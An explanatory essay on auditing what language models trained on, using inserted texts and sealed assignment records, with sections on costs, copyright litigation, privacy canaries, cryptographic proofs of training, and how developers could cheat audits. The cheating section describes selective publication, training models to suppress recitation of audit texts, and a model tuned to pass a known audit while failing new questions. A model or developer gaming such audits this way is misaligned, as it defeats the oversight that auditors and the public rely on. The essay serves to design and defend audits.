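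Before training starts, the developer runs the record through a hash function and publishes the resulting hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a commitment must reveal nothing about the contents and must prevent its owner from later passing off different contents as the original. When the developer finally publishes the record, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Changing even a single copy count would produce a different hash.

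The texts then have to get through the developer's own data cleaning. Deduplication software would reduce 256 copies to one, and a filter for personal data might delete the invented emails, so engineers have to add the texts after these filters or write exceptions for them. They also have to spread the copies through the whole training run, because Hubble's models did not retain texts that appeared only in the first quarter. Finally, they have to keep the held-out texts out of every later stage of training.

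A release would also require a log of what happened during training, which can differ from the plan. Apertus, for example, may have trained on only about a third of the planned copies of its second set of passages. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a signed training log could contain, including the versions of the data and code, hashed random seeds and a fingerprint of the finished model. An auditor of inserted texts would also want the training step at which each copy appeared.

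At the end, the developer gives the auditor the texts, the record, the log, and the model's token probabilities for each text.

| Stage | Who has to cooperate | Why it can't wait until training is over |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing texts | Auditor, data team, lawyers | The model can't have trained on texts that nobody had chosen |
| Random assignment | Auditor | Texts that people sort afterwards may differ in age, style or difficulty |
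| Sealing the record | Lawyers, and whoever keeps the sealed copy | The developer could fit a later record to the results |
| Exemption from filters | Data engineers | Nobody can restore copies that the software deleted before training |
| Insertion | Training team | Adding the texts would mean training again |
| Logging | Training team | The true copy counts may be impossible to recover |
| Handover | Management, lawyers, API team | It does come last, but without an earlier promise the developer could bury a bad result |

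A developer that misses the start could still insert texts during later fine-tuning, but it would then be measuring memorisation in that stage only.

### What it would cost

The computing cost of training on inserted text is small. Hubble's 79.9 million inserted tokens would make up about 0.0005% of a 15-trillion-token run, or roughly $500 if the run cost $100 million.

But the same number of copies would have a weaker effect in a larger corpus. Sixteen copies in Hubble's 500 billion tokens are as concentrated as 480 copies in 15 trillion. Multiplying all of Hubble's counts by 30 would bring the insertions to about 2.4 billion tokens, or 0.016% of the training run, and the cost to about $16,000. A very large model might need fewer copies. The one careful measurement of the effect on model quality, made on a small model, showed little or no loss at higher concentrations than this.

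Staff time probably costs more than computing. A reasonable guess is that the work would take a few engineers a few weeks. But the training run depends on those same engineers, and a mistake in the exceptions could let through text that the filters should have stopped. A manager about to start a $100 million run has good reason to refuse any change that isn't essential. The log could also reveal trade secrets.

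Publication also helps people who want to extract private data. With a list of inserted emails, an attacker could try thousands of prompts, see which ones make the model reproduce the listed emails, and use the same prompts to look for real ones. Reuel and colleagues list preventing such extraction as an open problem. The developer could reduce the danger by first giving the texts to an evaluator and fixing any problems the evaluator finds, but the fixes might work only on the listed texts.

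Once held-out texts are on the web, other developers will collect them, and the developer releasing them may too. The texts remain a fair comparison for the original model as long as nobody updates it with newer data, but the developer would need to prepare a new set for each new model.

### Whether the record would help the developer's opponents

A membership test that works on the released texts may also work on texts that the developer never listed, as the transfer from Wikipedia passages to exam questions suggests. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses texts that a model certainly hasn't seen to limit the share of false identifications, and gives copyright litigation as one reason for doing so. The developer in the example would publish about 333 such texts from old books. The novelist could score all of them along with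 a passage from her novel. If the model hadn't trained on her passage, and the passage was otherwise like the others, it would have only a 1 in 334 chance of scoring highest.

But a Victorian sermon and a recent thriller aren't matched texts, so the novelist's book might score higher for reasons unrelated to training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) warn that a cut-off chosen on one kind of text may give too many false positives on another. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on paraphrases and found that membership tests became much weaker, although the model had still learned the content. They conclude that such tests aren't enough on their own in a copyright dispute. A released record would strengthen the novelist's case but wouldn't prove it.

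There is little evidence yet on how courts treat these tests. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, according to Ertan and colleagues, the judge relied entirely on documents and the company's own admissions. The publishers suing OpenAI searched the training data directly, which makes a statistical test largely unnecessary. A calibrated test might be most useful to an author who is deciding whether to sue and can't see the data.

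A dispute over expert evidence is more relevant. In July 2026, the defendants in a California copyright case about Mosaic, an AI developer, asked the judge to exclude a witness who had used ChatGPT to decide whether a model memorised the authors' works, according to *Witness’s Reliance On AI Means He Can’t Be An Expert* (Mealey's, 2026). In August, apparently in the same dispute, the authors replied that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude an expert (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026). Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, US judges can consider a method's known error rate. An assignment record would give experts on either side such a rate, at least for the inserted texts. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) complains that lawyers already cite his research on memorisation as evidence both that models violate copyright and that they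 don't.

The developer may have more to fear from a different legal question, which is whether the model itself counts as a copy of a book. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that it does if someone could reconstruct a substantial part of the book from it almost exactly. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, write that US courts haven't yet faced the question, and predict that they will find a copy only where extracting the work is straightforward. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases.)

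If that prediction is right, faint statistical traces matter much less than recitation. If the audit found that the model recites most texts inserted 64 times in its training data, an author whose book circulates in hundreds of pirated copies could cite the finding, even though the inserted texts themselves infringe nobody's rights. The developer would answer that ordinary users never type the prompts auditors use. In the OpenAI case, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that courts should look at a model's outputs "under realistic conditions" to judge how far AI training transforms the original works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that tracks AI lawsuits, goes further, arguing that courts needn't make any finding on memorisation because authors must prove infringement.

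Keeping the results private wouldn't remove the risk, since a court can order a developer to hand over its internal measurements.

### What the developer gets in return

Corrected test scores are a modest benefit. A developer with a few hundred good unpublished questions could test its model on those instead, and Wei and colleagues use such a test as a baseline for their corrections. Insertion is worthwhile mainly when customers want a score on a familiar benchmark that has already leaked.

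Privacy claims look more promising. Several AI companies promise not to train, by default, on documents that business customers upload. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, point out that customers can't check this, and propose a test. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and gives good ratings to answers that include an odd pattern, such as a string of emoji. If the company trains on those conversations together with the documents, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce the pattern when the marker is present. On one set of documents, the test caught 67% of the models trained in breach of the promise, while wrongly flagging up to 10% of the others. Marked conversations had to make up 1% of the training examples. An outsider might manage that in a fine-tuning set of tens of thousands of conversations, but not in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

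A negative result from such a test is hard to interpret, because the test may be too weak. Auditors can check this by running the test on texts that the developer admits to inserting. If they can detect those texts but not a customer's planted documents of the same kind, the developer's denial that it trained on the customer's documents becomes believable. This works only for documents that would have appeared several times in the training data, since tests barely detect a single copy.

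Inserted texts can also protect a developer from a false accusation. *Robust Membership Inference for Large Language Models under Adversarial Generative Corruption* finds that membership tests can give AI-written text higher scores than genuine training data, even when the text came from a model other than the one being tested. An author who edits with a chatbot might therefore get a false match. The developer could run the author's test on its held-out texts, including some edited with a chatbot, and show how often the test wrongly identifies them as training data.

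That defence is most useful to a developer that didn't train on the book. A developer that trained on pirated libraries would give critics a better test and get little protection in return.

A developer can also get much of the benefit without publishing anything. It could insert the texts, seal the record, and open it only when doing so would help the developer. A court might order the record opened anyway, but customers and researchers would never hear about an unflattering result. A developer would need some further reward to publish, such as credit from regulators. Wei and colleagues suggest that the developers of Apertus, which isn't a commercial model, inserted texts partly to address stricter EU requirements. No regulator currently offers commercial developers a definite reward for publishing.

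The gains are probably enough today to justify a release by a company that fine-tunes models on hospital or bank records. Its customers ask about leaks, it has permission to use the data, and it can rerun the training if the first result is bad. The gains might also be enough for a developer that trains only on licensed text and wants to advertise that. For the largest developers, they look too small. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI, and a lawyer defending several of them could easily argue against a voluntary release. Medtronic, too, opened its data only under pressure.

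A legislature could encourage release with a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences if they meet set conditions. It might bar anyone from using a released assignment record to show that the developer trained on other texts. Authors would reasonably object to losing evidence. A narrower rule could preserve their right to inspect the training data and bar only the argument that measuring memorisation proves the developer knew it was infringing. A mandate would better address competition, because every developer's scores would fall, but legislators would first have to decide which models it covers and how many texts are enough.

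### How a developer could cheat

The simplest way for a developer to cheat is to publish a selective list. It could insert 12,000 texts and publish only the 6,000 that make the model look best. Sealing the record prevents this only if there is a single sealed record. A developer that publishes ten fingerprints, or doesn't say which one counts, can still choose among them afterwards.

The developer could also treat the inserted texts differently, for example by skipping more of their tokens during training or by later training the model not to recite them. The audit would then find almost no memorisation even though the model still recited other people's books. Cryptography alone doesn't prevent this kind of cheating. Luck and colleagues built a model that passed a cryptographically sound accuracy check with over 99% on the audit questions but scored below 30% on new questions of the same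 kind. The attack worked because the developer knew the audit questions in advance. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable.

One proposed remedy is to use audit data that is independent of the model and its training data. An assignment record can be only partly independent, because the developer must have the inserted texts to train on them.

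The auditor can at least supply the texts, send one of each matched pair, and keep the other until the developer has finalized the model, so that the developer can't pick easy texts or tamper with the held-out ones. Hiding the inserted texts from the developer is harder. The auditor could slip them into a delivery from an ordinary data supplier, but the developer's filters might then remove them, because engineers can't exempt texts they can't identify. Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, proposes a method that needs no help from the developer, in which authors plant rare words and phrases in their own work and keep the list in sealed escrow. His detection rates, between 33% and 78%, come from a simulation that assumed how strongly models would respond, so they don't show that real models would respond.

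An auditor can also check whether the inserted texts received special treatment by comparing them with famous ones. If a model reproduces the Bible and Shakespeare but none of the inserted passages that appear a similar number of times in the training data, the auditor should investigate further. Apertus showed a similar pattern for an innocent reason, a known weakness of its Goldfish loss.

### Proofs about scores and about training

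A different worry is that the developer reports false scores, or computes them on a different model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, address it with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on what to measure, such as the loss on each text.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
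3. The auditor chooses the texts and sends them.
4. The developer computes the loss and a proof that the committed weights produce it.
5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a sequence of 512 tokens, and checking the proof took less than half a second. At that rate, proving all 6,000 texts one at a time would take the developer about nine days. Proving the full calculation would take longer, as would using a larger model. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which a commercial developer may want to hide. The main limitation for an audit of inserted texts is that the proof establishes the model's loss on a text but not whether the model trained on it.

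Proofs of training are meant to cover that too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about both. An auditor could ask how many times a certain email occurs in the corpus and get a provably correct count. But such proofs are very slow to produce. Liang and colleagues cite one system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of an old image classifier, so even 18,000 steps would take half a year. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proof also exposes the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) acknowledges that work of this kind usually assumes the committed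 dataset is genuine.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol, called proof of training data, that is practical to run but does not provide mathematical certainty. The developer hashes every training document and combines the hashes into a number that determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one document would produce a completely different order. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training and gives them to a verifier along with the data and code.

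The verifier then uses the fact that a model briefly predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*ᵢ, the protocol measures:

*M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on *d*

The jump from *M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ₋₁) to *M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ) should be largest for texts that the developer used between those two checkpoints. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. If part of the run looks suspicious, the verifier can retrain that part and compare the results.

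In experiments on GPT-2, these checks detected when a developer had stitched two training runs together or left out part of the declared data. But the checks can miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few places. Choi and colleagues therefore say that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

The assignment record may help with this problem, even though the audited texts make up only 0.0005% of the corpus. It lists when the model trained on each copy, so the verifier doesn't have to search for unknown texts. The verifier can check whether the inserted texts jump at those checkpoints while the held-out ones don't, averaging over many texts to reduce noise. Choi and colleagues didn't test this use. If it works, it would catch a developer that listed texts it never trained on, and it might also expose one that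 suppressed them later, provided the checkpoints cover the later stages.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) goes to the other extreme by making training exactly repeatable. Ordinary training isn't, because different processors add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The team, from the company Gensyn, fixed the order of these additions and published fingerprints throughout training, so anyone can replay a single step on a home computer and get an identical result. An auditor checking inserted texts could replay the steps in the log, along with some random ones to look for unlisted training. But this made training about five times as expensive, for a model of only 1.6 billion parameters. At that ratio, a $100 million run would cost an extra $400 million, which no developer will pay to prove that a few thousand emails went into it.

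Most of these methods require a trusted party to see the data or the checkpoints. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public data trust that would check how developers train on its data, and predicts that commercial concerns would make developers hesitate. Encrypting the weights wouldn't help much, because the verifier would have to decrypt them to run the check. A custodian for inserted texts could manage with less access. Embedded evaluators could make the random draw and check the insertion. If their contracts allowed it, they could also keep the only sealed record and hold the checkpoints in case of a dispute. This would prevent most of the cheating described here at a small fraction of the cost of replayable training, but it would be less convincing if the developer paid the custodian or could dismiss them.

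### Who should receive the record

| Recipient | Main benefit | Main risk to the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Anyone can check the results and try better tests | Claimants and attackers can use the texts too | The held-out texts soon spread to other corpora |
| Vetted researchers | Independent tests under a contract | A court could still demand their results | Slow approval, and critics may not get in |
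| A regulator only | It can demand supporting documents and keep them secret | Fines, if the results reveal a breach | Few staff, and nobody outside can check its tests |

Public release is best for research, because membership tests keep improving and nobody knows who will invent the next one. It also makes the developer's claims most credible. Vetted access to platform data in Europe has been very slow to arrive, which weakens the case for release to vetted researchers as a compromise. A regulator could get the record from an unwilling developer more easily than researchers or the public could, but customers and authors would hear the least about what it learned.

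Delaying publication would give the developer time to fix leaks, but the delay has to be much shorter than the time the model is in service. Once a company retires a closed model, outsiders can no longer query it, so they can't use the assignment record to test it.

The developer could also divide the texts at random into thirds, publish one, give another to vetted researchers and leave the last with a regulator. Because the split is random, the model should recite texts from each third at similar rates. If a month after release it no longer recites the published texts but still recites the regulator's, the developer has probably patched the published examples without fixing the underlying problem. Each group would have only 2,000 texts, so weak memorisation would be harder to detect, and the developer might have to insert more texts.
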